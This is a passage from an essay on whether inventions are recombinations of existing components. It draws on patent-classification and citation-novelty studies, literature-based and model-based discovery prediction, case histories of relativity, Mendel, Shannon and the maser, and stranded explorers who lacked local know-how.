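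A fair test would therefore use documents written before an invention to list the components then in use and the methods of joining them, at a level of detail fixed in advance. It would then check whether the invention could be built from that list. If important inventions regularly required a component or method that wasn't listed, that would count against the recombination claim. Arthur's weaker version would still hold if the inventors found the missing items by observing something new, but not if they worked them out by reasoning, without joining anything on the list.

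Even if inventions are recombinations of existing components, recombination may not explain why people duplicate them independently. If a shared stock of components causes multiples, they should cluster in the years after the last necessary component becomes available, among people who have access to it. The explanation would be weakened if inventors with few components in common duplicated complicated inventions just as often, or if the arrival of the last component did not affect the timing. Long delays, such as the one before Europeans adopted the wheelbarrow, are already evidence against the strongest version, in which inventions come promptly once their parts exist.

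## Recombination measured in patents and papers

A fair test of the recombination claim requires lists of components, and patent and journal records come close to providing them. Patent examiners label each invention with the technologies in it, and scientists cite the papers they draw on. Researchers treat these labels and citations as components and count how often people combine them in new ways.

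### Patent codes as components

The US patent office long sorted inventions by technology codes, which eventually numbered about 161,000 in 474 classes. Code 505/160, for example, covered measuring and testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. Examiners gave every patent at least one code, and the codes described only the features that made the invention new, not all its parts.

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied the codes on US patents from 1790 to 2010 and counted a combination as new if no earlier patent had exactly the same set of codes. About 60% of patents had a new combination and 40% repeated an old one, and these shares hardly changed in two centuries. New codes, however, almost stopped appearing. Patents had already used some 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and the roughly seven million patents granted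 from then to 2010 added only about 11,000 more, or about one for every 600 patents.

Strumsky and Lobo (2015), in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, sorted patents by whether they create a technology, combine technologies or refine existing ones. They too found that patents rarely originate a technology, but they concluded that reuse had recently overtaken recombination as the source of most inventions. This is surprising because both also worked on the study that found a steady 60% share of new combinations. The definition of "new" may explain the difference, since whether most inventions count as recombinations can depend on whether one compares whole sets of technology codes or only pairs. For example, if three earlier patents joined A with B, B with C, and A with C, the first patent to use all three codes is a new combination as a set but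 contains no new pair.

Youn and colleagues found that inventors use a few combinations very heavily and most of them hardly at all, which makes duplication more likely. If inventors chose at random, they would almost never repeat a set, because the possible combinations far outnumber those anyone has tried, as in Weitzman's model. The 40% of patents that repeat a set of codes are not themselves duplicates, however, because the patent office is supposed to grant a patent only for something new. The codes for these patents therefore leave out whatever distinguished the invention from an earlier one.

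### What the codes hide

When the patent office creates a code, examiners also add it to older patents that fit. This keeps the records consistent, but it makes new categories look older than they are. The office created its nanotechnology class in October 2004, yet researchers using the updated records have variously dated the first nanotechnology patent to 1975, 1978 and 1986.

Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, found that 40% of patents from 1976 are now in a different main class. They also searched old manuals and reports for the number of classes in use at the time. That number rose by about two and a half a year with no long slowdown, whereas the updated records suggest that most classes date from the nineteenth century and that fewer and fewer were added afterward. Their result doesn't overturn the finding that new codes became rare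 after 1870, because they studied main classes and the 161,000 codes are much finer. But examiners backdate the finer codes in the same way, which could explain at least part of the decline.

The way the office classifies inventions adds to the problem. Since about 1900 it has mostly classified them by their basic function, so the class "Agitating" covers machines that wash clothes, churn butter or mix paint. One subclass for dispensing liquids contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. A device with an original mechanism therefore gets an existing code if its function is familiar. Conversely, a new code can partly reflect a new word for old components. "Nanotechnology" became a common label after the US government began to fund research under that name, and the class that followed included work that already existed.

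Arts, Hou and Gomez (2020) avoid the examiners' categories by looking for words and combinations of words that appear in patents for the first time. Their method is finer, but it too can count a new name for an existing thing as novel. Billington's *That's classified! Inventing a new patent taxonomy* compares several classification schemes on the same historical patents and shows that the choice of scheme can also change the results. Strumsky and Lobo's later paper *Sources of inventive novelty* reports the "same story" under two official schemes, so the finding that origination is rare may be more dependable than finer comparisons.

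A patent that cites no earlier patent can still combine many existing parts, because references in a patent mark the legal boundary between inventions and do not record where an idea came from. Such patents are therefore only possible counterexamples to recombination. CEIBS's *The emergence of new knowledge*, a business school's account of research on them, reports that inventors with narrowly focused experience were more likely to produce pioneering ones, and inventors with past successes were less likely to.

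Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues digitised about 1.6 million US patents for *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024) and found that radically new combinations increased sharply in the early 1920s, when companies were setting up industrial research labs. Teams in these labs produced a disproportionate share of the new combinations. In Youn and colleagues' data, the share of patents with several codes that drew them all from a single class fell from about half before 1930 to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War.

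The stock of components did not suddenly expand in 1920, so this suggests that people can get much more out of the same stock by organising differently. But inventors also began to rely more on academic research at that time, which may have given them components that patent codes don't record.

### Unusual combinations and their success

Inventors who use unfamiliar components know less about how those components will behave together. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, examined how this affects an invention's usefulness, measured by later citations, in about 17,000 US patents from May and June 1990. Patents with unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more.

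Unfamiliar combinations can produce more breakthroughs even if their average score is lower. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for familiar combinations, and an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 for unfamiliar ones. If a breakthrough needs a score above 25, only one familiar combination in 3.5 million is a breakthrough, compared with about one unfamiliar combination in 430. An inventor who wants a reliable income is therefore better off using familiar parts, even though a society that wants breakthroughs needs some inventors to try unfamiliar ones.

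Scientists seem to do best with a mixture. Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) treated journals as components and studied nearly 18 million articles. For each pair of journals, they compared the number of times articles cited both with the number expected if the references were shuffled at random. The difference, divided by the standard deviation across the shuffles, is the pair's *z*-score:

*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

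If a pair averages 100 joint citations under shuffling, with a standard deviation of 10, but actually has 40, its *z*-score is −6 and the pair is unusual. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) explains how to score a paper using the *z*-scores of all its pairs. The median measures how conventional the paper is, and the tenth percentile measures how novel its more unusual pairs are. According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), papers that were both highly conventional and highly novel were twice as likely as the average article to become hits.

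Such a paper may contain less recombination than the score suggests. A paper that cites fifteen journals has 105 pairs, and each journal is in 14 of them. A single journal from a distant field is therefore in 13% of the pairs, which is enough to determine the tenth percentile but barely moves the median. An otherwise ordinary paper could get a high novelty score because its author cited a source for a statistical method.

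Other researchers repeated the analysis with a different statistic and warned that the score ignores differences between journals and fields. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports that *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* accounted for 9.4% of the unusual combinations in that analysis. These journals publish work from every field, so a biologist who cites a biology paper in *Nature* beside one in a specialist journal has not necessarily combined anything.

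Measures based on unusual pairs of journals or patent codes can also miss new ideas. A chemist could have proposed Kekulé's benzene ring while citing only the journals that every other chemist cited. The patent on recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms, has 24 classification codes, but 20 of them come from one class.

Researchers can capture a paper's content more closely by using finer components. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) describes one group that used chemicals as the components and found that papers on new pairs were more likely to have a high impact than papers on established pairs. It also reports evidence of a bias against novel science. If readers and reviewers resist unfamiliar work, the success of mixed papers may partly reflect how much novelty scientists will accept. Citations alone can't distinguish this from how much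 novelty is most fruitful.

### How inventors reach distant combinations

Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson (2020), in *Exploring Uncharted Territory*, combined a measure of distance with interviews. They examined 1,535,878 US patents with application dates from 1990 to 2000 and called a patent an outlier if its codes differed from those of every existing patent by at least two subclasses. They found 120,957 outliers, or 7.88%. Later patents cited the outliers an average of 20.8 times and the rest 17.0 times.

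This seems to contradict Fleming, who found that unfamiliar combinations did worse on average. But the two averages don't account for differences between technologies, and 13% of the outliers were in miscellaneous chemistry, compared with 8% of other patents. Both studies also leave out attempts that never led to a patent. These failures are probably more common among strange combinations, so the average result of trying one is likely to be worse than either study suggests.

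Kneeland and colleagues then looked for the inventors of the 30 most distant patents, which were 11 to 18 steps from anything earlier, and interviewed inventors of nine. Some of the apparent leaps turned out to be long series of small steps. Jeffrey Turner, a biotechnologist at McGill University, isolated the milk-producing cells of mammary glands in 1993 and started a company to make enzymes in goats' milk. He then realised that spider silk might be worth more. His team licensed a method of cloning silk genes, tried it in cultured cells and in mice, and bred the first goats carrying silk genes in 1999. Each step followed from the one before, even though spider silk from goats is an odd combination. Inventors often don't patent such intermediate steps, so the final patent looks isolated in the records.

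Luck played a part in other cases. Surachai Supattapone was studying prions, misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the protein misfold too. He noticed that none of the samples he had treated to introduce new genes converted to the prion form, not even the controls, which should have. This led him to work on using dendrimers, which are branched synthetic molecules, against prions. His invention joins two distant subjects in the patent codes, but he started from an unexpected observation rather than from the idea of joining them. That observation added a new fact to the existing stock of knowledge.

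Some distant inventions also come from theory. Kneeland and colleagues cite researchers who predicted that carbon nanotubes would behave as conductors or semiconductors depending on the angles of their bonds, so inventors knew where to look before anyone had tried anything similar. Whether this counts as recombination depends on whether a consequence was already among the components before someone derived it. A lucky observation, a derived prediction and a deliberate combination can all leave the same unusual set of patent codes, so researchers can't tell them apart from the codes alone.

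### Predicting discoveries from the literature

Predicting discoveries from existing publications is a sharper test of recombination, because nobody can break a discovery into old parts before it has happened.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known early prediction in 1986. In Raynaud's disease, cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Swanson found papers reporting that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and their platelets unusually sticky. Other papers reported that fish oil thinned the blood and made platelets less sticky. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other, and Swanson proposed that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. In 1989 a small controlled trial found a benefit for people with the primary form of the condition, but not for those who had it because of another disease.

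Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". His prediction is good evidence that a useful combination can go unnoticed even when anyone could find both halves in a medical library. It is also evidence against the view that discoveries come promptly once their components exist. But he chose the case himself, and we cannot tell from one success how many similar links would have failed.

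In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. To check the method, they retrained the program on abstracts published before various cutoff years and each time took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Within five years, scientists were on average eight times as likely to have studied one of these as a random unstudied material.

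The result is impressive for a program that learned all its chemistry from word patterns. However, Tshitoyan and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the material later appeared in thermoelectric research, whether or not it worked well. The program may have learned partly what makes a good thermoelectric and partly what materials scientists tend to try next.

In 2023, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans added data on who wrote each paper to a program that predicts discoveries from the scientific literature. The program could then move from a material to a scientist who had worked on it, and on to that scientist's other subjects. This improved predictions by up to 400% over methods that used only the papers' content, and helped most where there was little literature. A combination is much more likely to be made soon if some scientist already knows both halves. Sourati and Evans also used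 the method in reverse to look for promising combinations that no scientist was well placed to make. If those combinations are as good as they seem, shared knowledge contains discoveries that nobody is about to make, let alone two people independently.

By 2025, researchers were using large language models to predict the results of experiments. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one of them with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The models might have seen some of the papers in training, although Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found none.

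Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by testing a model on AI research published after its training data ended. The model had to predict which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests. General-purpose models of the time did no better than chance, but a model that the team trained on earlier results and allowed to search the literature was right in 77% of cases. For a set of ideas about language processing, it was right in 64% of cases and human experts in 49%. Earlier papers therefore contain information about how untried ideas will perform, which specialists don't manage to use. In both studies, though, people had already come up with the ideas, and the models only had to judge them.

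All these methods measure what share of predictions come true, but the recombination claim is about what share of discoveries were predictable. If 25 of a program's 50 predictions succeed, it may still have missed 975 of the 1,000 discoveries that scientists made in the same period. Measuring the share of discoveries that were predictable would require starting with a list of important discoveries and checking how many could have been predicted from the earlier literature. Even then, a miss would be hard to interpret, because the discovery might have needed a new observation or the program might have overlooked a link already in print.

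## Case histories of seemingly singular insights

Patent codes and citations seldom record how a person reached a result, but letters, notebooks and printers' proofs sometimes do. With these documents, one can ask of a discovery that seems to have had only one discoverer which components that person inherited, which step they added, how close the nearest rival was, and how much later the discovery would have come without them.

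The waiting time is a counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2024) asked readers for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, arguing that researchers who want to make a difference can learn more from these than from multiples. The post's own suggestions included Albert Einstein's special relativity and Claude Shannon's information theory.

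### Special relativity

Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) has two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and everyone measures the same speed of light, *c*. It follows that people in relative motion disagree about time. If one observer gives an event the position *x* and the time *t*, another observer moving at velocity *v* gives it the time

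*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Hendrik Lorentz had published an equivalent of this formula in 1904, and Henri Poincaré put it in its modern form in a note of 5 June 1905, less than four weeks before Einstein's paper reached its journal. Poincaré had also stated a principle of relativity and described how to synchronise clocks with light signals. But Lorentz treated *t*′ as a mathematical aid, and according to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), an AI researcher's account of the history, Poincaré called it fictitious. Einstein took *t*′ to be the time that the moving observer's clocks show.

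The LessWrong post overstates how long the mathematics of special relativity existed before Einstein understood it. The post gives twenty years, but Lorentz had only an approximate version in 1895. A reply in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* quotes Einstein as writing that the theory "was ripe for discovery in 1905" and that he knew Lorentz's work of 1895 but not the later papers. If so, he rediscovered the formula independently, and the mathematics is a multiple. Only the interpretation may be a singleton, and without Einstein someone else would probably have reached it within a few years. The historian of physics John Norton writes in the abstract of *Einstein, Nordström and the early demise of scalar, Lorentz-covariant theories of gravitation* (1992) that few doubt a very similar theory would have emerged from the work of Lorentz, Poincaré and others.

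### General relativity

By contrast, Norton regards general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, as almost entirely the work of one person.

In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, which conflicts with special relativity because observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same instant. Most physicists expected a small correction to be enough. Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski each proposed a modified law of attraction, and Minkowski calculated that his law's predictions for the planets' motions differed too little from Newton's for astronomers to tell which law was right.

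Einstein tried a repair as well in 1907, while writing a review article on relativity. Norton (2005), in the later version of his paper, reconstructs what probably went wrong. If *g* is the downward acceleration of a body at rest, the most natural repair gives a body moving horizontally at speed *v* the acceleration

*a* = *g*(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Under the theory, a body moving horizontally at half the speed of light would fall with three-quarters of the usual acceleration, and a hot gas would fall more slowly than a cold one because its molecules move faster. For air the difference would be a few parts in a trillion, far too small for any experiment of the time to detect. Einstein rejected the theory anyway. He recalled in 1933 that he had not seriously doubted that all bodies fall with exactly the same acceleration, even before he knew of the best measurements.

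Einstein then started from a fact physicists had known for centuries, that all bodies fall alike. If they do, a person in a closed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and that extending relativity to accelerated motion would therefore give him a theory of gravity. The missing step was to make the old fact the foundation of a new theory instead of something for Newton's law to accommodate.

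Norton thinks that Einstein had "only the slenderest of grounds" for dismissing every theory of gravity that fits special relativity, and physicists soon found one in which all bodies fall at the same rate. Observations did not force him to reject them either. Zahavy points out that Newton's theory had only one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain by unseen matter.

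The mathematics, by contrast, was almost all inherited. By 1912 Einstein needed a general formula for the separation *ds* between neighbouring points in space and time:

*ds*² = Σ *g*ᵢₖ *dx*ᵢ *dx*ₖ

The ten independent coefficients *g*ᵢₖ convert coordinates into lengths and times, and in general relativity they also describe gravity. Carl Friedrich Gauss had used three such coefficients to describe curved surfaces, and Einstein had learned about them in a course he took as a student. In the summer of 1912 he moved to Zurich and asked a former classmate, the geometer Marcel Grossmann, for help. Grossmann found the mathematics Einstein needed in the work of Bernhard Riemann, Elwin Christoffel, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, who had extended Gauss's methods to any number of dimensions.

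Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, argues that Grossmann not only found the literature but also recognised what kind of mathematical object the *g*ᵢₖ were and extended the theory of such objects, which he named tensors. He also condensed Riemann's measure of curvature into a simpler one, the Ricci tensor. Ricci had published it in 1904, but it is missing from the 1901 survey that Grossmann relied on. Sauer therefore thinks Grossmann may have invented it independently, which would make one part of this apparently singular theory a doublet.

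Einstein and Grossmann now had nearly all the components, and Einstein's notebook from that winter contains the correct equations for weak gravitational fields. They abandoned these equations, partly because Einstein wrongly assumed that space around a stationary mass stays flat, and in 1913 they published a theory with different ones. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, concludes that they had narrowly missed the final theory and that their difficulties delayed it by about three years. On 4 November 1915 Einstein returned to another candidate from the same notebook, and three weeks later he had the final equations.

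The same two people had the components all along, so a missing component can't explain this delay. They combined the components almost correctly but discarded the result because their test was faulty.

### Rivals to general relativity

Three of Einstein's rivals came close to his theory of gravity, but he had influenced all of them. Max Abraham published a theory of gravity in early 1912 and, according to a University of Helsinki history, drew inspiration for it from Einstein's papers.

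Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, worked from 1912 to 1914 on a more conservative theory that kept special relativity. He managed to make bodies fall alike, but at the cost of making the lengths of rods and the rates of clocks depend on gravity. Nobody could therefore measure the flat spacetime that the theory assumed. In early 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that one could drop the flat background and restate the theory as

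*R* = *kT*

where *R* is a measure of the curvature of spacetime, *T* depends on the matter present and *k* is a constant. Gravity had become curvature by a second route, well over a year before Einstein had his own final equations.

Norton finds that Einstein often supplied the decisive ideas in Nordström's theory of gravity, and thinks "Einstein-Nordström theory" would be a more accurate name. Nordström thanked Einstein in his improved version of July 1913, according to Physics Today's *The amiable Einstein and Nordström*. If Nordström had worked alone, his theory would be the best evidence that someone else could have found the central idea of general relativity. Because he did not, Norton leaves open how quickly anyone would have reached curved spacetime without Einstein.

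The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume* describes Nordström's theory as a serious competitor to Einstein and Grossmann's, which then had no observations in its favour and had failed to explain Mercury's orbit. Nordström's theory predicts that gravity does not bend light, which the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted. But astronomers made those observations to test Einstein's prediction, and without it a theory like Nordström's might have gone unchallenged for a long time.

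The last rival was David Hilbert, a leading mathematician. Einstein lectured on his unfinished general theory of relativity in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and Hilbert took up the problem, drawing also on Gustav Mie's theory of matter. Hilbert presented a paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. The version published on 31 March 1916 contains equations equivalent to Einstein's, so for decades the accepted view was that Hilbert had finished first.

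*Belated decision in the Hilbert-Einstein priority dispute* (Corry, Renn and Stachel, 1997) overturned that view with a set of printer's proofs stamped 6 December. Unlike Einstein's theory, the theory in the proofs does not hold in all coordinate systems, and the explicit field equations are absent. Einstein's paper had appeared on 2 December, so Hilbert could have read it before he revised his own. *The Relativity of Discovery* (Sauer, 1998) concludes that Einstein cannot have taken his last step from Hilbert's paper. In *On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute*, the physicist Friedwart Winterberg objects that someone has cut a third of a sheet out of the proofs, which in his view makes them worthless as evidence. The missing piece leaves some doubt about whether the proofs originally contained the equations, but Hilbert states the restriction on coordinates in the part that survives.

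Whoever was first, Hilbert did not discover general relativity independently. He took the problem and much of the approach from Einstein, so at most he duplicated the last step.

How much later general relativity would have been found without Einstein depends on when one imagines him disappearing. If he had disappeared in November 1915, Hilbert or someone else would probably have finished the theory within months. If he had disappeared in the summer of 1912, Abraham and Nordström would still have had his papers on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, but perhaps neither would have looked for the mathematics of curvature. Before 1907, nobody else was working on the idea. Physicists might eventually have reached it from quantum theory. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down equations for a type of particle that could carry gravity, and by the 1960s Richard Feynman and others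 had shown that such a particle leads to Einstein's equations. They already knew the answer they were aiming for, so this is only weak evidence that physicists would have found the theory within about half a century.

### Mendel

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno), published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists made almost no use of them until 1900. This neglect makes his case informative for the same reason that Cavendish's unpublished discoveries are.

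Plant breeders had been crossing varieties for a century, and Mendel could buy pure strains of peas from seed dealers. He had also studied physics and the mathematics of combinations in Vienna. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds. In the next generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. To explain this, he supposed that a plant has two factors for each trait and passes on one of them at random. If both parents have one factor of each kind, a quarter of their offspring get two "wrinkled" factors, and only these are wrinkled.

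Mendel's new step was to count each trait separately and derive the ratio from chance. Others came close to parts of it. In the 1860s Charles Naudin, a French botanist, proposed that the characters of the two parents separate again in a hybrid's offspring, but did not work out any ratios. Darwin crossed two kinds of snapdragon and in the second generation counted 88 plants of one kind, 37 of the other and 2 in between. This is near a 3 to 1 ratio, but Darwin did not see a law in it.

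In the spring of 1900, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all published results like Mendel's. None of the three is a clear case of independent rediscovery, though textbooks often describe them that way, which would make Mendel's laws a quadruplet. The historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger found notes showing that Correns had read Mendel's paper by April 1896. De Vries left Mendel out of his first short report but credited him in a longer one, and historians disagree about whether he understood the ratios before he read Mendel. Tschermak's early papers suggest that he did not fully understand the ratios even after reading Mendel.

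The delay was therefore at least 34 years, and longer if the rediscoverers needed Mendel's paper to make sense of their own results. By 1900, biologists had also watched chromosomes divide and had come to think that particles in the cell nucleus carry heredity, which made paired factors a natural idea. Mendel made the discovery without this knowledge, so it wasn't necessary, but perhaps it made the discovery easy enough for several people to make at once. The historian Robert Olby argues that Mendel was studying how hybrids develop, not heredity in general. If so, the biologists of 1900 found something broader in his paper than he had put there.

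A reply in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* concludes that Mendel's work had little counterfactual impact, since others rediscovered it anyway. That may be right about his influence, but the discovery was still singular for its time.

### Shannon

Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Labs, published his theory of communication in 1948. The LessWrong post presents it as singular on the grounds that the closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist, was twenty years older and had none of the core ideas. The post omits Ralph Hartley, who in 1928 measured the information in a message of *n* symbols from an alphabet of *s* as *n* log *s*. It also omits Norbert Wiener, who treated signals as random processes during the war and published a measure of information much like Shannon's in 1948.

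None of them had Shannon's theorem about noise. Suppose that a line transmits 0s and 1s and gets one in ten wrong. Shannon proved that one can send about 0.53 digits of message for every digit transmitted on this line, and make errors as rare as one likes, by encoding long enough blocks together. Near-perfect accuracy had seemed to require sending almost nothing, because repeating digits reduces errors but slows the message. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8% but takes three times as long, and more repetition reduces errors further and takes longer still.

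He proved this by showing that codes chosen at random have a tiny average error, so at least one good code must exist, although he could not say which. He did not get this step from Nyquist, Hartley or Wiener, but the mathematician Paul Erdős had used an argument of the same form in 1947 for a problem about networks, so the method was at least available by then.

Shannon's best-known formula, however, was a multiple. It gives the capacity of a line with bandwidth *W* and a ratio *S*/*N* of signal power to noise power as

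*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Shannon wrote in his 1948 paper that Wiener, W. G. Tuller and H. Sullivan had independently developed similar formulas, though with somewhat different interpretations. Information theory therefore looks like a multiple discovery if one means the formula, but a singleton if one means the general theorem.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that others might have published first versions of Shannon's main results soon after he did, but that he saved the field a great deal of time by starting it and largely completing it at once. The participant informally estimates that such work usually takes five to ten people between five and twenty years.

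### The maser

A maser, the forerunner of the laser, amplifies microwaves. It relies on a principle Einstein described in about 1917: radiation can make an excited atom or molecule emit more radiation of the same frequency. Molecules in their lower energy state absorb radiation, and they normally outnumber the excited ones. In 1951 Charles Townes of Columbia University thought of using an electric field to separate excited ammonia molecules from a beam and send them into a metal cavity, where the microwaves they emitted would stimulate others to emit more. He and his colleagues had a working maser in 1954.

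The maser's scientific and technological predecessors had been in place for decades before Townes had the insight to combine them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter cites in an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily. Others had the same idea at nearly the same time, although the long delay can make it look like one unusual person's insight. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland described the principle at a conference in 1952. Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov worked out the theory of an ammonia maser in Moscow, where physicists had little contact with American colleagues, and published it in 1954. Basov and Prokhorov shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with Townes.

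So a discovery can be both late and multiple. The long wait counts against the idea that people combine components as soon as they can, but the cluster at the end suggests that something changed for all three groups. The most plausible cause is wartime radar work, which produced much better microwave equipment and gave physicists experience using it. Townes and Weber had both worked on radar. If good microwave equipment was the last component needed, the delay after it became available was only a few years. If 1930s cavities would have been good enough, the missing element was people who knew both quantum physics and microwave engineering. That would fit Sourati and Evans's finding that combinations come sooner when one scientist already knows both halves.

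Potter estimated how common such delays are by asking the AI model Claude when each of 166 inventions first became possible. By Claude's estimates, 90% appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward to make, but 30 came more than a century after they were first plausible. Of the 60 inventions after 1900, three-quarters took ten years or less, so a wait of three decades would be unusual. Potter cautions that these are a model's best guesses. Hindsight also weakens any such estimate, because an invention looks more straightforward to someone who knows how it works.

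### Judging what would have happened

A period when nobody knows of a discovery, or nobody pays attention to it, is the best evidence of how long it would have waited. Clancy's calculation for abandoned ideas also works here. If an independent discoverer would turn up every *m* years on average, the chance that none appears in *T* years is

*e*^(−*T*/*m*)

Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his work on the symmetries of equations remained unpublished until 1846. If independent discoveries of the theory came every five years on average, the chance of none in those fourteen years was 6%. If the average was twenty years, the chance was 50%. The absence of another discovery is therefore good evidence that nobody was about to find the theory, but fourteen years is too short to tell an average wait of twenty years from one of two hundred.

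Most discoveries have no such period. When a result appears in a leading journal, *T* is close to zero, so the absence of later discoverers provides almost no information, as Merton argued about forestalled multiples. Rivals also tend to throw away half-finished work. A LessWrong commenter suggests asking whether everyone in a small field said they were nowhere near the result, but adds that they may have said so out of graciousness and can't know what their students would have found a year later. The commenter prefers cases like Galois's, in which a lost result turns up and specialists immediately recognise it as an advance.

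Slow acceptance can make an idea seem unique to one person. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift has been proposed as a singular insight because geologists took decades to accept that continents move. But the American geologist Frank Taylor had published a similar theory in 1910, before Wegener.

A better candidate from the same discussion is the discovery that the Earth is a sphere. Greek philosophers had discovered this by the fourth century BC. According to a historical article quoted by one participant, everyone who has known it since learned it indirectly from Aristotle. Chinese astronomers watched eclipses for some two thousand years without reaching that conclusion. If the article is right, this is a rare case in which separated communities had the relevant observations and only one of them reached the conclusion.

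It is just as hard to establish that someone else would have made a discovery. A rival who nearly made it may not be good evidence, because much of a rival's progress can come from the discoverer, as it did for Nordström and Hilbert. Even a fully independent rival may not be enough. According to a LessWrong participant's summary, the historian Peter Bowler argues in *Darwin Deleted* that without Darwin, biologists would have developed other theories of evolution, and that natural selection would have come rather late. Wallace would still have written his essay, but biologists might not have built on it.

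### The steps that recombination does not explain

The maser and Mendel's laws came late, but both were recombinations, so neither seriously challenges the claim that people invent by joining existing components. Townes made the maser by joining a known effect to known equipment. Mendel applied the mathematics of combinations to plant breeding, which nobody else had thought to do.

Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem is harder to explain as recombination. Shannon drew on probability theory and earlier measures of information, but nothing in them suggested that errors could be made arbitrarily rare without the transmission rate falling to zero, and engineers had assumed this was impossible. The theorem follows from known mathematics, but that doesn't explain how Shannon found it, just as knowing that an adder is made of NAND gates doesn't explain how it was designed.

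Einstein's decisive step in special relativity was to remove the assumption of a true, universal time. Lorentz had kept that assumption alongside his formula, and Einstein kept only the formula. A theory that treats invention only as joining components can't account for this step. Even if the theory also allowed for removing assumptions, it would not explain why Einstein picked this one out of the hundreds that physicists held in 1905.

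General relativity is the hardest case to explain as recombination, because of the step Einstein took in 1907 rather than the mathematics of curved space. The principle of relativity and the fact that all bodies fall alike were both known by 1906, so in one sense he combined existing components. But Poincaré and Minkowski had the same two components and took the usual approach, which was to adjust the law of gravitational force to fit relativity. Einstein instead treated the way bodies fall as a clue that gravity is not an ordinary force, although he had no measurement that required this and no argument that Norton considers adequate. Zahavy calls this kind of step abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain a fact. The term distinguishes the step from deduction and from generalising over data, but it does not explain how Einstein came to choose that hypothesis.

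## How people cope with new domains: field cases and experiments

Einstein, Mendel and Shannon had each studied for years in the fields where they made their discoveries. Testing the inheritance claim requires seeing how far people get in a domain where they have no training or tradition. Some of the evidence comes from explorers stranded in unfamiliar country and from small groups that lost skills. The rest comes mainly from experiments in which volunteers try to improve something they have never seen.

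### Lost explorers

In 1860 Robert Burke set out to cross Australia from south to north. As Henrich and McElreath (2003) recount in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, he and three companions left their base camp at Cooper's Creek with six pack animals and food for twelve weeks. They reached the northern coast after eight weeks, but ran short of food on the way back and began to eat the animals. One of the men, Gray, died, and when Burke, Wills and King got back to the base camp, their support party had just left.

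The three men now had to live off the land beside a creek where Aboriginal people had plenty of fish and bread. They couldn't work out how to trap birds or rats, or how to catch the fish that their neighbours gave them. They saw local people making bread from the spores of nardoo, a water fern, and made some too. But nardoo is toxic unless the cook processes it properly, and they didn't know how. They ate what seemed to be enough but grew steadily weaker, and Burke and Wills died. The Yantruwanta people took King in, and he recovered and lived with them until a search party found him.

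Trial and error is a poor guide to foods that fill the stomach but do their damage slowly. Bitter manioc, a root crop, is one example. It contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that amounts too small to taste do serious harm over time. A clever cook who judged by flavour and by how everyone felt the next day might well leave out a necessary step.

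In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) add the case of Sir John Franklin, who sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships and three years' food to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the island, asked the Netsilik to teach him, and survived two winters.

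To catch a seal in winter, a Netsilik hunter had to find a breathing hole under snow, because on bare ice the seal would hear his footsteps. He felt out the shape of the hole with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it again, and hung a bit of down over the gap. When the down moved, sometimes after hours of waiting, he struck with a harpoon whose detachable head was tied to a line. Someone who knew all but one of these steps could easily go hungry.

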